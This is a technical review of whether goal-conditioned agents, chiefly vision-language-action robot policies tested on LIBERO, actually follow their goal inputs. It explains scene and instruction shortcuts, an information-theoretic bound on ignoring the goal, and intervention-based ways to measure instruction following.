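# Whether goal-conditioned agents obey their goal input

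## Goal inputs and what it means to obey one

A goal-conditioned agent is a trained system that receives two inputs each time it acts. One is an observation of its surroundings, and the other, the goal input, specifies what it should achieve. Examples include a robot that accepts typed instructions and a chatbot that carries out a task from a written prompt. This design is useful because one network can do many jobs, and the user picks the job at run time. But a network can receive a goal input at every step and still act exactly as it would have without one.

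A robot arm at a table with a bowl and a plate might be told to lift either one. The arm chooses its movements using a policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a when the agent observes s. Here s is a camera image together with the positions of the arm's joints, and a is a small movement of the gripper. This policy has no input for the goal, so nobody can tell it which object to lift. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g as input. For the same observation, π(a | s, bowl) and π(a | s, plate) are two distributions over movements. Nearly everything that follows is about whether those two differ, and whether they differ in the right way.

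Goal sensitivity is how much an agent's behaviour changes when only the goal input changes. Obedience is stricter because the behaviour has to change in the way the new goal requires. For example, a robot arm that lifts the bowl when asked for the bowl, but knocks over a lamp when asked for the plate, is sensitive to its goal input but doesn't obey the request for the plate.

### What a goal input looks like, and how training uses it

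The most exact kind of goal input is a target state, such as the coordinates where an object should end up. Anyone can check whether the agent succeeded by seeing whether the object is there. An object label (a code standing for "plate") is less exact, and has only the meaning that training gives it. A written instruction conveys more, at least to an agent that can connect the words to what the camera shows. Some agents take a desired return, the total reward they should collect over an episode. For language-model agents, the goal is in the prompt, usually mixed with a lot of other text.

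There are two main ways to train on such an input. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward that depends on the goal, for instance −1 at every step until the plate is in the air. In imitation learning, people record demonstrations, label each with its goal, and train the policy to match the demonstrator's action for each observation and label. Neither method checks directly that the policy uses g. Training pushes the policy to use g only in scenes that appear with more than one goal. If every episode at this table is about the bowl, a policy that always lifts the bowl earns full reward, or reproduces every demonstration, and the label adds no information. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states this limit on what the label can add as a bound on information.

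The idea of feeding the goal to the network as an ordinary input owes a good deal to *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015). A value function estimates how much future reward an agent can expect from a given state, and an agent can act by moving towards states of higher value. Earlier systems kept a separate value function for each goal. The 2015 paper replaced these with a single function V(s, g; θ), where s is the state, g is the goal and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. In its main design, one network turns the state into a vector, a second turns the goal into a vector, and a simple operation such as a dot product combines the two into a value. Schaul and colleagues hoped that similar goals would get similar vectors, so that the function would give sensible values for goals outside its training set. This worked to a limited extent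 in a small maze of four rooms. After training on goals in three rooms, the policy scored 24% on goals in the fourth, on a scale where random movement gets 0 and optimal behaviour gets 100.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) addresses a practical problem: an agent with a hard goal may never see a reward. The paper illustrates this with a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a target string, and the agent receives −1 until it matches the target. With more than about 40 bits, the agent almost never finds a match by chance. The method stores each episode a second time, replacing the original goal with the state the agent actually reached. The failed episode then counts as a success, and the agent learns from it how to reach that state. This substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not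 how the environment responds to them. A standard learning algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. In simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it), the algorithm solved none of the tasks without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports that this kind of relabelling is still the most common form, and that it assumes a yes-or-no reward for each goal and a function that maps any state to the goal it achieves. That function is trivial when the goal is a position but much less obvious when the goal is a sentence. The 2017 method joins the goal onto the state as a few more numbers in the network's input, and nothing in this format marks those numbers as the part to obey.

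### Vision-language-action models and the LIBERO benchmark

Much of the recent evidence on obedience comes from vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a robot policy built on a model that has already learned from large amounts of images and text. It turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers train it mostly by imitation, and hope that the underlying model's knowledge of what a plate looks like, and what "on the stove" means, will carry over to the arm. Three VLAs come up again and again in this literature: OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5. (The π in the last two is part of a product name, not the symbol for a policy.)

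Researchers usually test vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO (Liu, Zhu et al., 2023), a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks built to study how robots learn one task after another. Each task comes with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by a human operator. VLA papers mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and the instruction specifies which one by its location. In Object, the robot moves a different object in each task. Long has tasks with several stages. Goal keeps the same objects in the same layout and varies only what the robot should do with them.

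This sets Goal apart from the other three suites, where a scene usually implies a single task, so a robot can identify the task by recognising the scene. Lian and colleagues showed how much difference this makes by training one policy with instructions and a vision-only policy without them.

| Suite | Does the scene imply the task? | Success when trained with instructions | Success when trained without |
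|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Usually | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | Usually | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | Usually | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | No, ten tasks share a scene | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The policy without instructions did slightly better on Object, but on Goal it did about as well as a robot that always does the same one of the ten tasks. A high score on Spatial, Object or Long is therefore very weak evidence that a robot obeys its instructions.

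LIBERO's test procedure makes the scores even weaker evidence. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and success conditions and only small changes in where things start. Even a good score on the Goal suite doesn't show what the words contribute. When Liu and colleagues replaced the written instruction with a bare tag such as "Task 5" (for a different, smaller policy, on the Long suite), they found no statistically significant difference in performance. They explained this by suggesting that the encoded sentences served mainly to tell the tasks apart. An input can do that by selecting among learned behaviours, without setting an objective that the agent works out how to meet.

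### Ignoring, misusing and following a goal

Suppose the robot lifted the bowl in every training demonstration at this table, and a user now asks for the plate.

If the robot lifts the bowl whatever the user asks, then π(a | s, bowl) and π(a | s, plate) are the same and the agent is ignoring its goal input. Some VLAs come very close to this. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA-OFT in familiar scenes from the Object suite, with instructions that named a different object from the usual one. In 50 episodes, the robot never lifted the named object and lifted the usual one 94% of the time. With a blank instruction it lifted the usual object 90% of the time, so naming a different object had roughly the same effect as giving no instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a scene shortcut, meaning that the robot does the task that the scene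 was paired with in training.

A goal input can also change behaviour in the wrong way. Suppose the robot learned to lift either object with the bowl always on the left and the plate always on the right, and someone has since swapped them. When asked for the plate, the arm goes right and picks up the bowl, and when asked for the bowl, it goes left and picks up the plate. The instruction affects what the robot does, but the robot uses it to choose a remembered location instead of an object. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in π0, and in most episodes in π0.5, and named it an instruction shortcut. Goal sensitivity alone is therefore a poor test, because a robot that gets every request wrong at the swapped table would still pass.

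Other agents follow the goal, but only in familiar combinations of goal and scene. Such a robot lifts whichever of the bowl and plate the user names, as long as both are where they were in training. It fails if they are moved or if the user asks for something it never did at that table. π0.5 looks a lot like this on LIBERO. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured 98.0% success for it on the Goal suite and 10.2% when they removed the instruction at test time, so the instruction does determine which task the robot performs in those scenes. But Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found that its success fell by at least 42 percentage points on every suite when they swapped object positions or changed the requested task. The range of familiar combinations can be surprisingly narrow. Zhou and colleagues describe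 a model that could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both.

The remaining possibility is that the agent follows the goal in combinations it has not met before, as when the robot lifts the plate with the objects swapped or on a different table. This is what people usually have in mind when they give a robot an instruction. Some goals are further from the training goals than others, so saying that an agent generalises to new goals means little without saying how new they are. Andrychowicz and colleagues drew the target position at random for every episode, so their arm was almost always heading for a point that had never been its target before, but that lay inside the region it had practised in. The fourth room of the 2015 maze lay outside the region of the training goals, and performance there was far from optimal.

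A single model may fit more than one of these cases. An agent that follows goals only in familiar combinations may respond to unfamiliar ones with the scene's usual task or some other remembered movement. One episode is not enough to tell which case applies. In an episode described by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 was asked to put a plate on a cabinet and smoothly put a bowl there instead, which was the task it had been trained on. That episode alone would suggest that it ignored the instruction. But across 381 episodes with altered scenes or instructions, about half repeated the original task and another 15% carried out a different trained task. Chen and colleagues conclude from these switches that the policy was not simply ignoring language.

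Disobedience is different from incompetence. A robot that reaches for the requested plate and drops it has failed, but it has not disobeyed. Success rates count both as failures, so a low success rate on unfamiliar requests may not indicate disobedience, because those requests are often also harder to carry out.

To separate them, Fang and colleagues give the robot counterfactual instructions, meaning feasible requests for something other than the scene's usual task. They record whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the robot completed the request. In scenes from the Spatial suite, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of episodes but completed the request in only 34.4%, so many of its failures came after it had reached the right object. OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 6.8% of episodes and completed the request in 1.1%.

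Touching is a rough measure of trying. π0 also touched the scene's usual object in 37.1% of episodes, and since the two figures add up to more than 100%, it must have touched both objects in some episodes. Still, it clearly differs from OpenVLA-OFT. More practice at handling objects might help π0, but OpenVLA-OFT could already handle them well enough. Fang and colleagues found that, when given those same instructions to do something else, it completed the scene's usual task 80.7% of the time.

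## Why training can leave the goal input unused

OpenVLA-OFT learned to do the scene's usual task from demonstrations that had correct instructions. But in most of those scenes, a network could identify the task from the camera image alone, so using the instruction as well would have helped little, as a short calculation shows.

### What a policy loses by ignoring the goal

Imitation learning can score a policy by its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. With base-2 logarithms, log-loss is measured in bits, so a policy that gave that action a probability of one half loses one bit. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in the same unit. H(g | s) is the average uncertainty about the goal g that remains after seeing the scene s. This uncertainty is 0 bits for a scene that always comes with the same goal and 1 bit for a scene that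 comes equally often with each of two goals.

A policy that reads both the scene and the goal can at best bring its average log-loss down to H(a | s, g), the uncertainty about the action a that remains even with both in hand. A policy that reads only the scene can at best reach H(a | s). The difference is the price of ignoring the goal, and it equals the conditional mutual information between the action and the goal:

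I(a; g | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, g)

This quantity is symmetric, because the goal reveals exactly as much about the action as the action reveals about the goal. Swapping the two gives

I(a; g | s) = H(g | s) − H(g | s, a) ≤ H(g | s)

The inequality holds because H(g | s, a), the uncertainty about the goal that remains when both the scene and the action are known, is never negative. A policy that never reads the goal can therefore get within H(g | s) of the best possible loss, and H(g | s) is close to zero when the scene nearly determines the goal.

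Lian and colleagues use this bound to explain why VLAs neglect their instructions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, put it in terms of training loss: if the image leaves at most ε bits of doubt about the instruction, the best vision-only policy has a loss at most ε above that of the best full policy. They assume that ε is small for most robot datasets, and do not derive it. Their example is a visible drawer, which suggests that the instruction is to open or close it. (That is two tasks, but the image usually settles which, since nobody asks a robot to open an open drawer.)

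The actual penalty for ignoring the goal can be lower than the bound. For example, putting the bowl on the stove and putting it in the drawer both start with reaching for the bowl. During the reach, the correct action is the same for both goals, so a policy incurs no penalty for ignoring the goal, even if the scene doesn't show which one was given.

Suppose a robot trains in a large collection of scenes. In 95% of them, people always ask for the same task. In the other 5%, they ask for either of two tasks equally often. Then H(g | s) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 bits. A policy that handles objects perfectly but ignores the instruction succeeds in all the one-task scenes and in half of the episodes in two-task scenes, so its success rate in training is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5%. An engineer seeing this would probably blame the other 2.5% on dropped objects. But if a user asks for anything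 new in a one-task scene, the robot will still do the usual task.

Averaging over time steps makes the extra loss from ignoring the goal even harder to see. Once the arm is moving toward the plate, its path reveals the goal. For a policy that remembers the episode so far, the extra loss over the whole episode is therefore at most the initial uncertainty about the goal. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, as in LIBERO's Goal suite, that is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Over a 100-step episode, this averages about 0.03 bits per step, yet a policy that ignores the goal will do the wrong task nine times out of ten.

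Xu and colleagues blame an imbalance in the data, since a demonstration has many frames but only one instruction. This imbalance reduces the instruction's share of the loss, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the Goal suite learn to use the instruction even though each demonstration there also has only one. The Goal suite differs in that it shows the same scene with different instructions.

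The bound also applies to parts of an instruction. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes. If every training instruction describes something to do, the word "not" never distinguishes one task from another, and a policy can ignore it without performing worse in training.

### When the instruction gives away the movement

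The same reasoning works with the inputs exchanged. Let a now stand for a whole movement, chosen from a finite set, and s for the layout of the objects at the start. A policy that reads the instruction but not the layout pays

I(a; s | g) = H(a | g) − H(a | g, s) ≤ H(a | g)

If the bowl is always on the left and the plate always on the right, each instruction goes with one movement and H(a | g) is close to zero. This allows an instruction shortcut, in which the policy ignores part of the scene. It may still need the camera to time its grasp, but it can move in the right direction without locating the plate.

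A dataset can easily let a policy ignore either the image or the instruction. If each scene has one task and each object has one place, either input is enough to identify the task and choose the movement. Training then doesn't determine how much the policy will rely on each.

Training a policy to rely more on one input may also make it use the other less. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used altered versions of the LIBERO suites to compare π0.5 with LangForce, which Lian and colleagues had trained to tie its actions more closely to its instructions. When the instruction named a different object in Spatial scenes, LangForce succeeded 48% of the time and π0.5 only 1%. When the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded less often than π0.5, at 11% against 20% on Spatial and 4% against 38% on Goal. Xu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies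 too heavily on language and neglects the visual cues it needs to adapt to a new layout. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Models trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues ran three pilot experiments to measure how much the instruction mattered on real benchmarks. In each, they trained a VLA with the instruction masked out and compared it with the same kind of model trained normally. One experiment produced the LIBERO results in the table above, where performance collapsed without instructions only on Goal.

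Another experiment used RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Over 24 tabletop tasks, the model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the normal model 47.8%. Both models failed more than half the time, but hardly any of the failures seem to come from not knowing the task.

In the remaining experiment, they trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large and varied collections of real-robot demonstrations. The model without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. When they tested the model without instructions in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training images, it almost never succeeded.

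Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable, but one is about 60% higher than the other. The figures also can't be read as bits, because the loss is a squared error and not a log-loss. They regard the vision-only policy's collapse in SimplerEnv as the key evidence for a vision shortcut. The collapse shows that a policy trained on images alone can fit its data fairly well and still be useless elsewhere. But the full model averaged 55.2% on the simulator's four tasks, so it had not learned the vision-only policy. If anything, this experiment suggests that the instructions mattered.

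The pilots show that a model can score well on RoboCasa and on three of the LIBERO suites without ever having seen an instruction. A model trained *with* instructions may still use them on those tasks, because two models can get the same score in different ways.

Even when the scene identifies the task, VLAs trained with instructions can differ widely in how much they depend on their prompts. Grant and colleagues gave blank prompts to several such models. On the Object suite, where Lian and colleagues' model needed no instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of episodes. π0.5 dropped to 31.6%, and SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, to 0.0%. With the correct prompt, all three had succeeded in about 90% of episodes or more.

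Failing on a blank prompt doesn't prove that a model obeys its goal input. SmolVLA may fail because the prompt is unfamiliar. It also failed with one-word and irrelevant prompts.

The bound fits the differences between suites better than the differences between models. With a blank prompt, every VLA that Grant and colleagues tested on both suites did much worse on Goal than on Object. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, scored 12.0% on Goal and 96.0% on Object, and π0.5 scored 5.8% and 31.6%. The ambiguity of the scene predicts on which suite a given model will most need its instruction, but not how much it will need it.

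### A shortcut that training permits but may not find

The bound shows that ignoring the goal adds little to the best achievable loss on the training data. Whether a network ends up ignoring it depends on factors the bound doesn't include, such as what the network had already learned and how the optimisation went.

Lian and colleagues go too far in arguing that when the scene determines the instruction, ordinary training cannot teach the model any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already captures. I(a; g | s) is averaged only over the scene-goal pairs in the training data. Suppose nobody asks for the plate in training. A robot that would lift the plate if asked then has I(a; g | s) = 0 on that data, and so does a robot that would lift the bowl regardless. The two robots have the same training loss and differ only when someone asks for the plate.

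Their Bayesian formula for the policy has a gap in the same place:

π(a | s, g) = p(g | a, s) p(a | s) / p(g | s)

If a goal never occurs in scene s, p(g | s) and the numerator are both zero, so the policy is undefined. The robot's behavior then depends on what it learned from other scenes or in pretraining. If the word "plate" mattered there, the robot may well lift the plate.

Meta-learning researchers encountered this problem several years before it appeared in VLAs. Meta-learning trains a system to pick up new tasks from a few examples. In each training round, the system receives a few labelled examples from one task and then a test question from the same task. The examples correspond to the goal input, since they show the system which task it is facing, and the test question corresponds to the scene.

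*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network can learn to ignore a task's examples when one function can answer the test questions of every training task. In one task, the network had to judge how far an object in an image had turned from its standard orientation. That orientation is a convention that differs from object to object, so for a new object the network can only learn it from the examples. But with just 50 objects in training, a network could memorise all 50 conventions, recognise the object in the test image and answer without using the examples. It would do well in training but have no way to handle a new object.

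They define complete memorisation as I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0, where ŷ is the system's prediction, D the examples, x the test question and θ the trained parameters. This mutual information describes the trained system, whereas H(g | s) describes the data, and the bound does not determine how far apart the two are. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) adds that memorisation comes in degrees, with systems giving more or less weight to the examples.

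In the orientation task, Yin and colleagues found that training runs on the same data could end in either complete memorisation or a system that used the examples. The outcome depended on the random starting point and on chance in the optimisation. The runs that memorised had lower training error, so choosing a run by its training error would have favoured memorisation.

The two outcomes also appear across papers that used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Yin and colleagues gave each character a fixed label throughout training, which makes memorising possible. A standard method called MAML then got only 7.8% of new characters right when choosing among 20, where guessing gets 5%. Penalising the information stored in part of the network raised this to 83.3%. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, also used fixed labels, but in an easier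 version with five choices. They avoided memorising by stopping training early, and MAML reached 98%.

On harder images, Rajendran and colleagues found that a system classified new classes more accurately when it couldn't learn to answer from the test image alone during training. They used a standard set of photographs called Mini-ImageNet, kept the same classes together in each training task, and changed only whether the labels stayed fixed or were shuffled. Shuffling gives the same image different correct answers in different rounds, so the system has to use the examples. Accuracy on new classes was 30% with fixed labels and 43% with shuffled ones. Also mixing the classes into new groups added only 3 more points.

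They also proved that if random labels carry H(ε) bits of randomness, independent of the data, and nothing else about the answer is lost, then the uncertainty about the answer given the test question rises by exactly H(ε). To regain its old accuracy, a system has to get at least that many bits from the examples.

### Whether ignoring the goal is simpler

A common argument that training will find the shortcut, and not merely permit it, appeals to simplicity. Xu and colleagues (2025) reason that a vision-only policy is simpler because it has one fewer input, and conclude that training will produce it. Pan and colleagues similarly call a single function that solves every task the simplest solution for a meta-learner.

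Yin and colleagues argue that a system that memorises is more complex than one that reads the examples, because it has to store the answer to every training task in its weights instead of getting the answer from the examples. They therefore penalise the information in the weights. On the orientation task, this penalty cut MAML's error on new objects from 5.39 to 2.26.

The disagreement is about whether to measure a policy's simplicity by the inputs it uses or by the associations it must store. A robot policy that ignores instructions uses fewer inputs, but it must store which task goes with each scene. With ten scenes, that is probably much easier to learn than the meaning of "plate". With a hundred thousand varied scenes, a rule like "go to the object named in the instruction" may be simpler, especially for a network whose pretraining already connected words with images. A preference for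 simplicity might therefore lead a policy to ignore instructions when the dataset is small and follow them when it is large.

General pressure towards simple networks doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's parameters small, reduced another meta-learning method's error on the orientation task only from 8.48 to 6.86, compared with 2.89 for the targeted penalty. Rajendran and colleagues even found that MAML did substantially better on this task without weight decay.

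A network can also retain information about the instruction without acting on it. Grant and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity in each VLA's late layers, and it identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, even where the prompt had little effect on behaviour.

### Causal confusion

A demonstrator lifts the bowl because someone asked for it. The look of the table affects how to reach the bowl, but it predicts which object to lift only because it correlates with the request. A policy that chooses the object by the look of the table therefore uses a correlate of the demonstrator's choice instead of its cause.

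de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this kind of mistake. They illustrate it with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road it fails, because the light won't come on until it brakes.

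Their experiments, on two control problems and three Atari games, gave networks a similar clue by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the observation. Networks with the clue needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the clue was better at predicting the demonstrator's moves on recordings held out from training but scored worse when it played.

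They point to the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by other researchers, in which one network also saw the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general symptom as low error on recorded data but poor performance once the agent is in control. Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal whether an agent uses its goal input, because if the bowl table always comes with a request for the bowl, it does so in those demonstrations too. De Haan and colleagues show that telling a cause from a correlate requires an intervention, such as switching the brake light on by hand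 and watching whether the expert brakes. The equivalent for a robot is to change the instruction and keep the scene the same.

Extra information can cause this failure in meta-learning too. Yin and colleagues had systems learn sine curves of various heights from a few points. The systems did this easily until they also received a label identifying each training curve's height. Then they relied on the label instead of the points and did badly on new curves.

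Robot arms may be especially prone to one form of this problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes agents that see their recent past and learn to repeat their previous action. Similarly, when a VLA sees that its arm is halfway to the bowl, the arm's position is a good guide to the next movement, whatever the instruction was. The instruction then matters mostly in the first moments of an episode, which are a small part of the training data.

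### When a policy can do without the goal

Leaving the goal out of the policy's input can be harmless, and is sometimes the better design. In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on long tasks that break down into subgoals, such as the steps of loading a dishwasher. The usual approach gives the current subgoal to both the policy and the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. VADAR gives subgoals only to the critic, so the policy acts from the observation alone.

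VADAR matched or beat the policies that received subgoals. On the dishwasher task, it was the only method in the main comparison whose training converged on a solution. On PreSoakPan, it reached nearly twice the success rate of the next-best method. On some easier tasks, the methods performed about equally.

These gains don't show that reading a goal is harmful, because VADAR also changes how training works. Its critic learns about every subgoal at each step, and its policy learns to favour actions that help with later subgoals as well as the current one. When Saxena and colleagues gave a subgoal-reading policy the same training on PreSoakPan, it nearly matched VADAR. In a separate test, they left a policy unchanged and used critics only to choose among its proposed actions. On a tea-arranging task, VADAR's critic raised success from 23% to 55%, while a critic trained only on the final reward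 left it at 23%.

The information bound explains why removing the subgoal reduced performance so little. In these tasks, the current subgoal is the first unfinished step. If the robot can see which steps are finished, the scene determines the subgoal and H(g | s) = 0. The final goal is also fixed, so no user will ask the policy to do a different step next. In the example with the bowl and the plate, H(g | s) can be just as low in training, but a user may still ask for the plate.

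## How to test whether the goal input controls behaviour

Whether a goal input controls behaviour is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. The basic experiment is to give the agent the same observation with two different goal inputs and compare what it does.

Two runs with different goals share the same observation only at the first decision, because the camera images differ once the robot arm moves differently. A test that covers a whole episode can therefore fix only the starting point. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight tasks this way. It starts each task from the same scene and robot position and gives the policy six to twelve instructions, which vary the goal, the procedure or a detail such as how far to open something.

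### A worked example

Suppose a scene contains objects A, B and C, and everyone in training asked for A. A tester runs 100 episodes with each of two requests and notes which object the agent goes to. These invented figures describe two agents:

| Agent | Request | Goes to A | Goes to B | Goes to C | Goes to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "A" | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| First | "B" | 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
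| Second | "A" | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | "B" | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

The first agent goes to A, its old task, in 95% of runs when told "A" and in 70% when told "B". The instruction therefore changes the rate of going to A by 25 percentage points, which is clear evidence of goal sensitivity. But the agent's following rate for B, the share of runs in which it goes to B when told "B", is only 20%.

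A following rate is meaningful only relative to a baseline, which is how often the agent goes to the same place when told to go elsewhere. If the agent also went to B in 20 of the 100 runs when told "A", a 20% following rate would be no evidence that the instruction affected its behaviour. Here the agent never went to B when told "A", so the instruction accounts for all 20 percentage points.

The second agent is far more sensitive to its goal input, with the instruction changing how often it reaches A by 95 percentage points. But its following rate for B is 0%, because it goes to C when told to go to B.

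A tester can measure sensitivity with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between an agent's two rows. It is 0 when the two requests produce the same behaviour and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. The first agent's distance is 0.25 and the second's is 0.95.

Conditional mutual information also works, as long as the tester chooses the request by coin toss instead of taking it from the training data. The outcome of a run then gives about 0.12 bits of information about the request for the first agent and 0.93 bits for the second, out of a possible 1 bit. Neither measure depends on what the request means, so neither can measure obedience.

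The same comparison works on single actions, by measuring how far π(a | s, A) is from π(a | s, B). For robots, whose actions are continuous movements, a simple measure is the mean squared difference between the movements the policy predicts under the two instructions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculated this for four robot policies in *Encoded but Not in Control*. Replacing the instruction with a random, unrelated sentence generally changed the predictions most, naming another visible object changed them less, and naming an absent object changed them least. But the changes in π0.5's predictions usually didn't take the arm to the right place. When the instruction named another visible object, π0.5 headed for that object in 13.0% of runs and for the original one in 86.5%.

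Sampling error also makes a following rate from only ten trials very imprecise. *ManipScope* (2026), a robot benchmark, gives an interval of 13.3% to 28.9% around a score of 20%, which matches the standard 95% interval for 20 successes in 100 runs. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the same formula gives 6% to 51%. Fang and colleagues ran ten trials per instruction on a physical arm.

### Changes that leave the old action correct

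Chen and colleagues call a change to the instruction or the scene a nuisance if the old action still works, and counterfactual if success now requires a different one. Rewording "lift the bowl" as "pick up the bowl" is a nuisance change. Asking for the plate instead is counterfactual, and so is swapping the bowl and the plate while still asking for the bowl.

Paraphrase tests use only nuisance changes, so they can't show obedience. A robot that ignores language altogether will pass, because the action it was going to take anyway is still correct. A robot that matches the new sentence to the nearest training instruction and repeats the movement that went with it will also pass. (Failing is more informative, since it shows that the wording affects behaviour when it shouldn't.)

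The two kinds of change can give very different results for the same model. On LIBERO's Object suite, Chen and colleagues measured 99.0% success for π0.5 with reworded instructions and 11.0% with instructions for a different task. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, scored 97.6% and 9.0%. A benchmark that averaged the two would give π0.5 a robustness score of 55% and hide the difference.

### What the agent was trying to do

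Success rates alone also hide what the agent attempted. An agent that succeeds in 20% of runs when told "B" may have dropped B in the others, or gone to A. Fang and colleagues' count of contacts with the named object, which they call the grounding rate, helps to tell these apart. But since a gripper can touch two objects in one episode, Zhang and colleagues instead record where it first closes, which gives each episode a single answer. (For tasks without a grasp, such as pushing a plate, they use the first contact.)

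Even this measure can give an agent too much credit. Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object in five tasks, but in two of them the new location was one where the robot had learned to reach for something else, so it might have gone there out of habit. Leaving out those cases reduced the number of times π0.5 reached the moved object from 42 in 200 episodes to 29.

Reporting how often the agent does the old task also helps explain why it doesn't follow the instruction. If it follows the instruction in 20% of trials and does the old task in 70%, this suggests that the scene's usual task is competing with the instruction. If it never does the old task, it is failing in some other way.

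*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores intent and execution separately at each stage of a multi-stage task. Intent is whether the robot goes for the right object, place or action, and execution is whether it completes that step. In one set of tasks with rearranged objects, GR00T N1.6 scored 23.7% on intent and 5.8% on execution, so it often failed to carry out a step after choosing correctly. *RoboFollow* also reserves 20% of the score for stopping once the task is done, so a robot loses marks if it does what the user asked and then carries on with something else. *InstructMove* (2026) also uses stage-by-stage measures to separate misunderstood instructions from poor control.

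Agents with equal success rates can also behave differently. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with a shifted camera in which π0.5 dropped the bowl, picked it up again and still counted as successful. The drop shows a problem with quality rather than obedience to the goal, but a success rate misses both kinds of problem.

Where automatic measures are too crude, people can watch the episodes and label them, as Chen and colleagues did with π0.5. A second person labelled 117 of the 381 episodes, and the two labellers agreed in 91% of those 117 on whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour.

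### Taking the goal away

One way to test whether the goal matters is to train another policy that never receives it, as Lian and colleagues did. This mainly tests the benchmark, because it shows whether a policy needs the goal to score well there.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, found that a policy with only 0.09 billion parameters and no language encoder matched or nearly matched the best reported results on LIBERO, so a top score evidently doesn't require a model that understands sentences. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, had already recommended that researchers working on navigation and question answering publish baselines without language and baselines without vision.

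Benchmark designers can also make the goal necessary by reusing scenes across tasks. Guo, Xie and colleagues put 75 training tasks into only six scene set-ups, so the average uncertainty about the task once the scene is known, H(g | s), is 3.78 bits. They calculate 0.88 bits for LIBERO's four suites together, nearly all of it from the Goal suite.

A tester can check whether a trained model needs its goal input by blanking that input. Retraining can't show how an existing model works, because it produces a new one. If the original model still does the task with the input blank, it didn't need the goal in that scene. A drop in performance is ambiguous, as it was for SmolVLA, because the model may have needed the goal or may have done worse only because an empty input was unfamiliar.

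Fang and colleagues found that π0's success rate on the Object suite fell from 98.8% to 26.8% when they removed the instruction at test time. The scene alone identifies the task in that suite, but π0 may not have learned to infer the task from it, or it may have identified the right object to lift and still moved badly.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared several ways of corrupting an instruction on LIBERO's Long suite. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to an empty instruction but comparatively little to one that named objects absent from the scene. Both changes remove the name of the right object, so the models probably reacted strongly to the empty instruction partly because it was unusual. However, an instruction with the wrong nouns still has other words that might identify the task.

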